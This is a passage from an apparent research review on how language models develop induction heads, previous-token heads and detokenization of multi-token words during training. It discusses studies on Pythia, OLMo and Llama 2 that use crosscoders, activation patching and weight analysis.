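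The 124-million-parameter model has more closely spaced checkpoints, with 89 over 17,600 steps. For this model, Xu dated the emergence of heads by the variety of their outputs instead of by selectivity. Xu measured variety by applying the RankMe formula to what each head writes at the last token of each test sequence. A value near 1 means that the head writes nearly the same vector whatever the text, and Xu counted a head as having emerged at the first checkpoint where its value was above 15.

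| Final type | Heads | Mean step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5 | 840 | 800–1,000 |
| Current token | 14 | 1,257 | 800–2,400 |
| Previous token | 9 | 1,556 | 800–4,600 |

On average, induction heads again appear first, though the earliest head of every type appears at step 800. The previous-token average is high because some of those heads appeared very late, and an induction circuit can form before they do. The measure also can't identify what a head was doing when its score crossed 15. Head 4:4 in Pythia 1B scored 27 at step 256, when its induction ratio was only 0.2. Any head whose output depends on the tokens it reads will score highly, including one that later changes its role.

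### Heads that lose the induction pattern

Researchers often determine when a circuit formed by identifying its heads in the finished model and tracing them back through earlier checkpoints. Xu also screened all the heads at each checkpoint and found that many early induction heads were no longer induction heads by the end of training. The overlap between the first circuit and the final one, measured as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

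Similar overlaps between earlier and later circuits can result from different changes during training. Pythia's figures are consistent with a first circuit of five heads that lost three and gained one, so that two of the six heads are shared. OLMo's circuit gained heads and lost none. OLMoE lost its two strongest early induction heads, whose ratios fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1, while another head's ratio rose from 25 to 165.

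Previous-token heads changed little in Pythia and OLMo, where fewer than ten lost the pattern at any threshold. They changed more in OLMoE. Heads that attend to the first token, known as attention sinks, never lost that pattern in any of the three models.

This difference can bias comparisons of timing. A study that traces back only the heads identified at the final checkpoint will miss early induction heads that have since dropped out, and may date the circuit too late. In Pythia and OLMo, the same method would miss few previous-token heads, so they could seem to emerge first partly because more of the early ones remained. The step-1,000 result for Pythia avoids this problem because Xu screened every head at that checkpoint.

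A head can still contribute to accuracy after losing the induction pattern, though not all do. In Pythia, removing the three heads that later lost the pattern lowered accuracy on B by 10.2 percentage points at 6 billion tokens but had no clear effect at the end of training, when all three had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, however, head 6:1 switched from attending to B to attending to the earlier A, and removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Removing head 3:15, which attended to the earlier A throughout and never had the induction pattern, lowered it by 3.2 points.

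Xu treats these heads as the part of the induction circuit that finds the earlier occurrence. In the usual circuit, the induction head finds that occurrence itself, using previous-token information, so OLMoE may use a different mechanism. Either way, a screen for the induction pattern misses some of the heads that induction depends on. Each of the three models comes from a single training run, and different heads would probably drop out in another run.

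### The same components from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several kinds of attention head through the training of five sizes of Pythia model. They used tasks rather than attention patterns to find the heads. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much every connection mattered to a task and looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored the heads in that set for induction and other behaviours.

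In one task, the model had to supply a later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1732. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models became able to do this task immediately afterwards. The other task with such scores was indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should choose Mary, the name that occurs only once. The heads that copy the right name emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on this task.

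These dates were similar across a fortyfold range of model sizes. The largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, learned to identify the indirect object at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter one. The induction date is also closer to step 1,000, where Xu found the head in Pythia 1B, than to the milestone at 6 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues scored only heads inside a task's circuit, and they warn that circuits found while a model performs poorly are generally not meaningful. An induction head that formed well before the model could compare years might therefore not show up until later, so the close match in timing between heads and abilities may be partly a product of the method. Tigges and colleagues didn't score previous-token heads, so their results can't show whether those formed first.

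### Copying a name before suppressing it

Tigges and colleagues reported that performance rarely falls once a model has begun to learn a task, but it can fall a long way before that point. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models on indirect object identification and found that, for a period early in training, the models gave the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one.

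| Model | Lowest point | Tokens | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Step 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 31.7% |
| Pythia 410M | Step 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 29.3% |
| Pythia 1B | Step 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 36.3% |

The 160M model's loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout the dip. Nine other 160M runs, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, also fell below chance. A separately trained 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps reached its lowest point at step 2,850.

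To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that seemed to push the models towards the wrong name and replaced their output with an average taken from prompts without a repeated name. This shifted all four models tested towards the right name. They then substituted the other name only in the information these heads read at the repeated name's first mention. The heads' contribution shifted to the substituted name, which is good evidence that the heads copy names.

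In the finished 160M model, head 8:9 corrects the error by lowering the probability of the repeated name. The head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name at step 2,000, but 85% by step 3,000. Putting the finished head's weights into the step-2,000 model switched that model's average preference to the right name. Across the three model sizes, such transplants closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early model and the finished one.

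So these models copy names from context before they learn to suppress the wrong one. This doesn't show when previous-token heads emerge, because the copying doesn't have to be induction. The prompt ends in "to", and the earlier "to" is followed by "the", so a head following the standard induction rule would predict "the" instead of a name. A head that attends to names wherever they occur could predict the wrong name without any previous-token information.

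Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. Suppression might become useful only once the model has a wrong answer to suppress, or the order might come from the training data. They suggest interfering with copying during training and measuring the effect on suppression. Similarly, the order in which previous-token and induction heads form in these larger models doesn't show that the later type depends on the earlier one.

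The dip also appeared with two-token names, each made up of a first name and a surname. The 160M model gave the right full name the higher probability in 7.5% of prompts at step 2,000, 26.7% at step 3,000 and 93.3% at the end of training. A model can copy such a name one token at a time, so neither the dip nor the recovery is evidence of detokenization.

*Detection Without Suppression*, an ICML 2026 abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of this work, reports that during the dip, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) could tell with 99% accuracy whether the second name was a repeat. But a probe on the untrained model already reached about 89%, probably because random attention mixes earlier tokens into each position. A probe for whole words at the last piece of a split word could also do well on an untrained model, so using one to date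 detokenization would require that comparison.

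## How finished models join word fragments, and what that implies about order

Attention scores and copying tests don't show whether a model has combined "R" and "alph" into "Ralph". Researchers have mostly studied that step in finished models, where they can look for the neurons and heads involved and interfere with them. These experiments show which parts detokenization relies on, which rules out some of the orders in which those parts could have formed, but they can't show when detokenization emerges during training.

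### Neurons that respond to pairs of tokens

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the word "de-tokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units* for a pattern they saw in early layers. They had trained models with a new activation function that made MLP neurons easier to interpret, then read the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Many early-layer neurons responded to the last piece of a multi-token word, such as "ing" after "Trend". Some neurons near the output did the reverse, helping the model write out a word such as "stragglers" piece by piece. Elhage and colleagues called this picture very preliminary, and in a later note they were more doubtful about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

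In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied 21 compound words, such as "social security", in Pythia models. For each compound, they looked for neurons that were active on the pair but not when either word appeared with a different word. They found many that separated the two cases almost perfectly. Over a wider range of text, though, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated pairs. A model can still tell the pairs apart by combining neurons. The summed activation of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data.

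Gurnee and colleagues also point out a constraint specific to Pythia's design. Attention and the MLP in each Pythia layer run in parallel, so the MLP doesn't receive that layer's attention output. The first layer's MLP therefore has information only about the current token, and neurons that respond to a pair of tokens can't appear before the second layer.

### A neuron that needs both fragments

A threshold neuron of the kind that Bietti and colleagues describe can be written more simply. Let $c$ be the amount along the token-identity direction for "this is *alph*" and $p$ the amount along the previous-token direction for "the one before was *R*", each 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. The neuron adds them, subtracts 1, and outputs the result only if it is positive:

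$$n = \max(0,\; c + p - 1).$$

| Text | $c$ | $p$ | $c + p - 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "R" then "alph" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another token, then "alph" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "R" then another token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind uses the same formula for "Michael Jordan", along with a test for whether a neuron really combines its inputs. The test is to take the output when both tokens are present, subtract the output for each token alone, and add the output for neither. Here that gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The column before it gives $1 - 0 - 0 - 1 = 0$, as any linear function would.

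In a real model, the directions overlap because there are far more tokens than dimensions. If "alf" lies partly along the direction for "alph", with $c = 0.3$, then "R" followed by "alf" produces an output of 0.3. The neuron can avoid this by doubling its input weights and subtracting 3 instead of 1. The right pair still gives $4 - 3 = 1$, but the wrong one gives $2.6 - 3 = -0.4$. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination of large input weights and strongly negative biases mainly in early layers.

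A neuron that detects two words produces a different kind of false positive. If a neuron for "Ralph" also responds to "Har" and "vard", it is active on "Harvard" but also on "R" followed by "vard". A second neuron could detect "Ralph" and some third word, and its false positives would be on other pairs of fragments. Only "Ralph" would activate both neurons, so a sum over several neurons can be reliable even if each one alone is unreliable.

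Even this account is too simple for at least some multi-token names. Google DeepMind's team studied how a pretrained model gets from an athlete's two-token name to the right sport. Heads in the first two layers brought the first name to the surname's position, and the MLPs in the next five layers derived the sport from the two names. Among the neurons that directly affected the predicted sport, the median neuron's own threshold accounted for only about 23% of the combining that the test detected in it. Earlier layers had already done the rest, which is evidence against single neurons joining the names in one step. This result may not carry over to ordinary split words, because the experiment concerned facts about people. If it does, a multi-token feature develops across several layers and would be hard to date to a single point in training.

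### The layer at which a word becomes readable

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, used three tests to measure at which of Llama 2-7B's 32 layers the last fragment's vector comes to represent the whole word.

| Test on the last fragment's vector | Words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can a simple classifier tell words from nonwords? | Real words, and nonwords made by shuffling their fragments | Rises from layer 2, peaks at 89% in layer 13 |
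| Is the whole word's input embedding the nearest one? | Single-token words, split at random | Rises after layer 4, peaks above 80% around layer 15 |
| Can the model repeat the word when given only this vector? | Words that the tokenizer splits | Up to 64% with vectors from layers 5 to 7 |

The classifier reached only 61% when it used the second-to-last fragment, so it wasn't just detecting fragments that often occur together. In the repetition test, the model couldn't repeat 22.6% of the words from any layer's vector. It may have no unified representation of those words.

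The layer at which fragments appear to be joined depends heavily on the test. A vector can contain enough information for later layers to recover a word well before the vector resembles that word's input embedding. The repetition test has a different weakness, because the model might also be able to spell out the name from a vector that stored "R" and "alph" side by side without joining them.

Kaplan and colleagues also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs that already resembled the whole word. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is somewhat circular, since they used the same kind of comparison with embeddings to choose the outputs and to measure the damage. A second experiment avoids that problem. They split country names and had the model name the capitals.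 Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the country's name, but only to 74% when they removed random ones.

Attention seems to contribute earlier. In the first two or three layers, the last fragment of a two-token word attended to the fragment before it much more than a single-token word attended to the token before it. The last fragment's attention to the fragment before it fell by up to about 90% in later layers.

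### Attention that looks for a particular partner

The neuron in the example needs a head to supply $p$, but that head doesn't have to attend to the preceding token in every text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out from the weights alone what the first-layer heads of the smallest GPT-2 attend to. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. Let $e_i$ be the token embedding at position $i$ and $r_i$ the position vector. Leaving out normalisation, a head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ splits into six terms:

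$$s_{ij} \approx e_i^{\top} W e_j + r_i^{\top} W r_j + e_i^{\top} W r_j + r_i^{\top} W e_j + b^{\top} e_j + b^{\top} r_j.$$

The matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $b$ comes from its query bias. The term $e_i^{\top} W e_j$ depends only on the two tokens. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and ranked all 50,257 tokens by this term. In head 7, the top two were " sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

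They tested this across the vocabulary by checking whether the term ranked tokens that often precede the current one above tokens that don't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88. The other eleven heads scored between 0.29 and 0.81.

The position-dependent terms $r_i^{\top} W r_j$ and $b^{\top} r_j$ together favour nearby tokens, so Head 7 tends to attend to tokens that are both close to the current one and likely partners for it. Like the n-gram heads in small models, such a head could supply the first half of many words but score too low on random tokens to count as a previous-token head.

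The weights show where a head tends to attend, but not whether the model uses what the head copies. The analysis also covers only one layer and doesn't explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring words that don't belong together.

### Swapping parts between two split words

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested the roles of attention and the MLP by intervening on both. They took 8,933 English words that Llama 2-7B's tokenizer treats as single tokens and split each into two fragments. The model's input contained only a start-of-text marker and the two fragments.

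They measure success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between two vectors at layer 30, the second-to-last layer (they number layers from zero). One is the model's vector at the word's last fragment, and the other is its vector for the same word as a single token. The split "po/or" scores 0.91, so the model recovers "poor" well, while "err/or" scores only 0.48.

Canonicity also correlates with how often the model predicts the same next token after a split word as after the intact word. The top predictions matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. After "ad/vanced", the model continued much as it would after "advanced", but after "advance/d" it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

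Busigin and Pinter then built more than 6,000 pairs of splits that share their second fragment, such as "po/or" and "err/or", and more than 6,000 that share their first, such as "fo/lder" and "fo/od". In each pair, one split succeeds and the other fails. To find out which component matters, they used activation patching:

1. Run the model on the successful split and save one component's output at the last fragment.
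2. Run it on the failed split, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish, and measure how similar its layer-30 vector is to the successful word's.

They report how much of the gap between the two splits the patch closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}} - s_{\text{failed}}}.$$

Each $s$ is the similarity to the successful word. When the first fragments differed, patching the layer-1 attention output raised this similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful split had a similarity of 0.91, so patching closed $0.25 / 0.47$, or 53%, of the gap.

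| Pair | Fragment that differs | Patching layer-1 attention | Patching an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "po/or" and "err/or" | First | 53% | At most 28% (layer 2) |
| "fo/lder" and "fo/od" | Second | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

When the second fragment is the same in both runs, any difference at its position must come from attention. The attention patch makes the model treat "err/or" somewhat like "po/or". When the first fragment is the same, attention writes almost the same vector in both runs, so patching it changes very little. With the attention patch, the share of failed splits whose top prediction matched the successful word's also rose from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 3.9% when the patch came from an unrelated word.

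The result for attention is firmer than the one for the MLP. When second fragments differ, the MLP's output can carry information about the second fragment alone, so the 53% doesn't prove that the MLP combined anything. Patching from a split with the same second fragment but a different first one would help separate the two explanations. The 28% for pairs that differ in their first fragment and the effect of removing the layer-1 MLP's output are better evidence that MLPs use the information attention brings. When Busigin and Pinter removed that output, canonicity dropped from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP.

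Three heads accounted for most of the attention effect, together closing 39% of the gap. Their output was only slightly aligned with the whole word's embedding (average cosine similarity 0.053), so attention seems to pass on some information about the first fragment rather than the finished word. These could be previous-token heads, but the experiment can't establish that. The only tokens to attend to were the start marker and the two fragments, so a general previous-token head could behave the same way as a head that looks for fragments likely to pair with the current one.

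### Ordinary phrases, longer words and other models

A head that carries information from the preceding token would do so in any text, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". These have no single-token version to compare with, so they measured similarity to the successful run's own layer-30 vector. By that measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary sequences and 50.8% for split words. Early attention therefore doesn't produce the large effect for every pair of neighbouring tokens. Fixed phrases such as "social security" may behave more like split words, but the comparison doesn't settle that.

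Words with more fragments take more layers to join. The vector at the last fragment contained enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-fragment words and by layer 6 for six-fragment words. Some of the information passes through the fragments in between. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions of five-fragment words at one layer, canonicity fell by at most 21%. If each head could look back only one token, the corruption should have blocked nearly all the information still in transit from the first fragment, so some heads probably look further back.

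They ran similar tests on eleven more models. In all twelve, attention brought in information from the earlier fragment and MLPs then used it, but the number of layers this took varied with how the model represents position.

| Position method | Models | Layer that closes 80% of the gap, two fragments | Same, four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B; GPT-J 6B; Llama 2-7B; Gemma 2 2B | 1–3 | 5–6 |
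| ALiBi (a penalty that grows with distance) | BLOOM 7B1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned position vectors | GPT-2 Large and XL; GPT-Neo 1.3B; OPT 1.3B and 6.7B | 5–10 | 11–17 |

All three Pythia models reached 80% at layer 3 for two fragments. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that rotary embeddings let a head pick out the preceding token directly, while models with learned position vectors must first compute which token that is. GPT-J reached 80% at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5, though they share a training corpus and a tokenizer. This fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in size. The GPT-2 figures are consistent with Kamoda and colleagues, since a first-layer head can attend to the right fragment long before the model has finished forming the word.

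The main limitation is that every test word also exists as a single token. The model could therefore learn a representation of "poor" from ordinary text, and only had to produce that representation from fragments in the test. Names and technical terms that are always split into several tokens have no single-token representation to recover. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles them, and Kaplan and colleagues give a reason for doubt, since they found words that Llama 2-7B could never repeat.

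### What has to come first

A transformer's representation at "alph" can depend on "R" only if attention has moved information about "R" to that position. So at any checkpoint where mature detokenization works, the attention that carries this information must also work. This would be true even if later attention layers, rather than MLPs, combined the fragments.

But the argument doesn't require previous-token heads to form first. A head that attends from "iens" to " sap" and from "alph" to "R" is enough for those words. In Hoogland and colleagues' small text-trained model, the heads that later became previous-token heads first handled common n-grams. If larger models develop similarly, some words could have multi-token features before any head scores high enough to count as a previous-token head.

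The two parts could also develop together. Let $a$ be the attention that "alph" pays to "R", and $w$ the neuron's weight on the previous-token direction. The neuron's input for "Ralph" is then $1 + wa - 1 = wa$. Suppose a head attends evenly to ten tokens, so that $a = 0.1$, and the neuron doesn't yet use the previous-token direction, so that $w = 0$. Raising $w$ to 0.5 gives a response of 0.05, while raising $a$ to 0.6 instead gives no response. In this toy case, sharper attention increases the response only once $w$ is above zero, so the neuron has to start learning first, much as the later layer did in some of the synthetic tasks. While attention is still even, detokenization is crude, because an "R" anywhere among the ten tokens would have the same effect.

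Attention to the preceding token also improves other predictions in ordinary text, so it could sharpen without the neuron, and the dependency is consistent with either history.

A model can appear to detokenize without using attention. If "alph" nearly always follows "R" in the corpus, its embedding alone can come to resemble "Ralph". Examples from Busigin and Pinter suggest that the last fragment matters a lot. The splits "sh/own" and "med/ian" work well, while "show/n" and "media/n" fail, and a single letter does little to identify the word it ends. A test that looks for "Ralph" at the last fragment might therefore succeed at checkpoints where attention contributes nothing. Testing pairs of words that share their last fragment avoids this problem.

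Layers also don't necessarily learn in the order that information passes through them. When Llama 2-7B processes "po/or", information passes through layer-1 attention and then the layer-1 MLP. The architecture fixes that path, so information took it even at the first step of training, when neither component did anything useful. The finished mechanism may also differ from the original one, since many of the first induction heads in Pythia 1B had lost that role by the end of training.

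The paired design would suit Pythia's public checkpoints. At each checkpoint, researchers could patch attention between splits that share their last fragment, and score the same heads for previous-token attention on random text. The single-token vectors also change during training, so researchers would need to check that similarity rises more for the right word than for unrelated words. If the patch started to work before the previous-token scores rose, that would be good evidence that detokenization can begin without a general previous-token head.

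## Following features and multi-token words across checkpoints

To find when detokenization emerges, researchers need to compare a model's representations across checkpoints. This is difficult because the directions that encode a feature can change during training. Two groups have used crosscoders, adapted to handle this problem, to follow features through Pythia's training. They found when features for the preceding token and for repeated text emerge. There is much less evidence about whole words, and most of it comes from attention heads that read them.

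### How a crosscoder follows a feature

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's internal vector as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. With a separate dictionary for every checkpoint, researchers would have to guess which feature in one matches which in the next. A crosscoder is a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, run the same text through every checkpoint $\theta$ and call the resulting vector at token $x$ $a^\theta(x)$. The crosscoder then computes

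$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\theta\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\theta f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^\theta,$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero and $\hat a^\theta$ is the reconstruction of $a^\theta$. Each feature $i$ has one activation $f_i(x)$, which all checkpoints share, but its own decoder vector $d_i^\theta$ (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\theta$) at each checkpoint. Training minimises

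$$\sum_\theta \lVert a^\theta(x) - \hat a^\theta(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\theta \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^\theta\rVert\big),$$

where the second term is a penalty for using many features.

Suppose a feature is active on "alph" after "R", and the model's vectors contain a matching component at step 3,000 but not at step 512. A long decoder vector at step 512 would make the reconstruction less accurate and increase the penalty, so training shrinks that vector towards zero and leaves the one at step 3,000 long. Researchers therefore use the decoder vector's length, or norm, as a measure of the feature's strength at each checkpoint.

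Ge and colleagues checked this reading with linear classifiers that predicted from one checkpoint's vectors alone whether a feature was active. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so features with short decoder vectors were indeed harder to detect. Only the shape of a feature's curve is meaningful, though. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that doubling a feature's activations and halving all its decoder vectors leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Ge and colleagues therefore rescale the curves in their overview to peak at 1.

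### Most new features start near step 1,000

The main crosscoders cover the middle layers of Pythia 160M and 6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They use 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained model, dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. The previous checkpoint is step 512, so this second group could have started forming somewhat earlier.

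Before then, the models' predictions had moved close to unigram and bigram statistics. Ge and colleagues found that the KL divergence from each distribution quickly fell to a low value, while the training loss approached the entropy of the two distributions. They estimated those distributions from only 10 million tokens, which is a small sample for 2.5 billion possible pairs and probably makes the bigram entropy estimate too low. The timing still agrees with the better-sampled curves from Belrose and colleagues.

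Ge and colleagues conclude that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. A model can learn bigrams with hardly any new features, since predicting them requires only the current token's identity. In a GPT-2 model that the researchers inspected by hand, the features present at initialisation carried token-level information.

New features also started near step 1,000 in that GPT-2 model and in two more Pythia 160M runs with different seeds. The pattern held when the crosscoder was fit on different text and when the number of checkpoints was reduced to 16. The result is solid for small models, but step 1,000 falls within Pythia's learning-rate warmup, and these checks did not vary the warmup.

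Most of the new features lasted for more than 60% of the sampled checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, come at step 1,000 or later, so any of these features that was absent before then must have passed the strength threshold by about step 2,000 and stayed above it almost to the end.

### The change of direction

Ge and colleagues also compared the direction of each new feature's decoder vector across checkpoints. Directions before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to those after it. The directions then rotated slowly, and the final direction still resembled the one just after step 1,000.

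This is weaker evidence of a reorganisation than it seems, because a feature that hasn't formed yet has a very short decoder vector whose direction is largely arbitrary. Two arbitrary directions in 768 dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so a feature that first formed at step 1,000 would look much the same.

Better support comes from the weights. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of to activations, and measured how much the matrix changed between checkpoints. In three sizes of Pythia, it changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. So these models do change a lot around step 1,000, though this evidence comes from the unembedding matrix rather than the middle layer.

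### Complexity and timing

To test whether complex features form later, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 score 100 randomly chosen new features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex). The correlation between this score and the step at which a feature peaked was 0.309. This is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.002$), but the score accounts for only about 10% of the variance in when features peak.

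In a case study that fits the same tendency, features for plural nouns appeared before features for the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". The model needs these later features when such a phrase separates a plural subject from its verb.

The scale is not much use for dating detokenization because its lowest score is for a "single specific word or token". A feature for "Ralph" as one token and a feature for "R" followed by "alph" should both get a 1.

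### Rules for previous-token and induction features

Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three familiar types of feature among the 32,768 in the 6.9B model. The rules are based mainly on the 20 text samples that activate a feature most strongly.

| Type | Rule | When most appear |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token before the active one is the same in over 80% of cases, and the active token itself is the same in under 30% | Steps 1,000–5,000 (2–10 billion tokens) |
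| Induction | Active on the second A in "A B … A B" but not on the first, in at least 20 instances | Steps 10,000–100,000 (21–210 billion tokens) |
| Context-sensitive | Over 4,000 activations in the 20 samples, but under 2 million in 100 million tokens of text | Steps 10,000–100,000 |

The later range describes induction and context-sensitive features together, so it is only a rough date for either type.

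A feature that is active on whatever follows "the" passes the first rule. A feature for "R" followed by "alph" fails it, because the active token is always "alph". Ge and colleagues set the rule's 30% limit to exclude features for bigrams and longer sequences. Their early date therefore applies to representations of the previous token, such as "the one before was *R*". The rule removes the features that could be evidence that the model represents "Ralph" as a unit.

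Ge and colleagues note that this order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads, though the order alone doesn't show that they do.

### Why induction features get later dates than induction heads

Pythia 1B had a head with a clear induction pattern by step 1,000, and Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in most Pythia sizes soon after 2 billion tokens. The main range for induction features starts later, at 20 billion tokens. Several differences in what the two methods measure could explain the gap.

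An induction head is a general mechanism, and researchers score it on random tokens. Features in a middle layer are more specific. For example, one might respond to repeated names and another to repeated code. An induction head could therefore contribute to new features long after it starts working. A crosscoder that reads a single layer also captures only part of what induction heads do, because it misses what heads in later layers write to the residual stream.

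The rule is also strict, since it would reject a feature that responds weakly to the first "A B" and strongly to the second, even though that feature might be an early form of an induction feature. All checkpoints share a feature's activations, so the samples used to classify it reflect the whole of training rather than what the feature did when it first appeared.

The most concrete explanation for the late dates is in Ge and colleagues' appendix. In Pythia 160M, they found three features that were active on long repeated passages, each during a different stretch of training. When they searched dictionaries of several sizes for similar directions, nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature, but larger dictionaries split the concept into more features over time. Features that split off later are then dated late, even though the concept was already present. Ge and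 colleagues call this splitting rare and saw it mostly in features that are active very often, so it probably explains only some of the late dates.

Step 2,000 is much closer to the dates for heads. The range of 10,000 to 100,000 steps is best taken as the period when many specialised induction features grew, not as the time when Pythia learned to continue repeated text. The order of the two types is better supported than the size of the gap, but splitting may make even the order look clearer than it is, since it seems to affect induction features especially.

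### From word pieces to names

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time. One of them covers Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, which is roughly steps 512, 2,000 and 136,000. They were interested in subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and estimated how much the removal of each feature would hurt this choice at each checkpoint. If $E_i^c$ is the estimated effect for feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, its share is

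$$\frac{|E_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{c'}|}.$$

They took the ten most important features at each checkpoint and labelled each one by reading the text that activated it most. Some of the results are below.

| Feature's label | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Word piece "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
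| Compound and multi-word nouns, mostly scientific | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Multi-word names and titles | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The shares shift from detectors for particular tokens to more abstract ones, and Bayazit and colleagues see a similar trend from language-specific to more universal features in BLOOM, a multilingual model. The shares measure how useful a feature is for agreement, not whether it exists, so the table doesn't establish that detokenization progressed from pieces to compounds to names. For example, the compound-noun feature has a share of zero at 1 billion tokens, but it may have been either absent or merely irrelevant to the verb. The choice of task also favours plural endings such as "-ans".

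The last two multi-word labels also describe whole classes of phrases. A model could detect that a token is part of a name from capital letters and context without representing that particular name. So the table is weak evidence that Pythia 1B distinguished some multi-word units by 4 billion training tokens, and it does not show whether the model had combined the pieces of any particular word.

### Heads that attend to the ends of words

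A later head can copy a word as a unit only if the model has already combined the word's tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) describes heads that seem to copy words this way and calls them concept induction heads. For example, "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word comes up again, an ordinary induction head at "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and copies it, while a concept induction head attends to "wing", the last token, where the model is likely to have stored the whole word.

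To find them, the researchers built prompts in which random tokens and then a multi-token name occur twice. They saved a head's output from just before the second occurrence of the name and inserted it into a run where the first half of the prompt had been replaced. The head's concept copying score is the average change in the probability of the name's *second* token:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{head's output inserted}) - P(c_2)\Big).$$

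A head that helps predict a name's second token before the model has read the first may be carrying the whole name. For ordinary induction heads, the researchers used random tokens instead and measured the change for the first token.

In a two-token name, the second token is also the last, so a head could score well on this measure by attending to the end of the name and copying only that token. Tests on the fully trained Llama 2-7B are more persuasive. Removing ordinary induction heads broke the copying of nonsense but left translation intact, while removing concept heads damaged translation. When the researchers moved the concept heads' output from a Spanish–Italian prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one, the model expressed the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese, which could not happen if the heads copied only word pieces.

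Feucht and colleagues computed both scores across checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia 6.9B. In OLMo, some of the strongest concept heads had high token copying scores before they became concept heads, which suggests that concept heads can develop out of ordinary induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. They show the top four heads of each type as examples and do not report when either type emerges.

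This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring whether induction or whole-word representations emerge first, but the evidence is indirect. Some heads in one model switched from copying tokens to copying words, but detokenization could have existed long before any head used it. The date when a concept head appears is therefore at best the latest possible date for the representations it copies. The researchers also showed the heads with the highest scores, so their examples may miss heads that copied words early and then changed role, as many early induction heads in Xu's models did.

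### Token erasure

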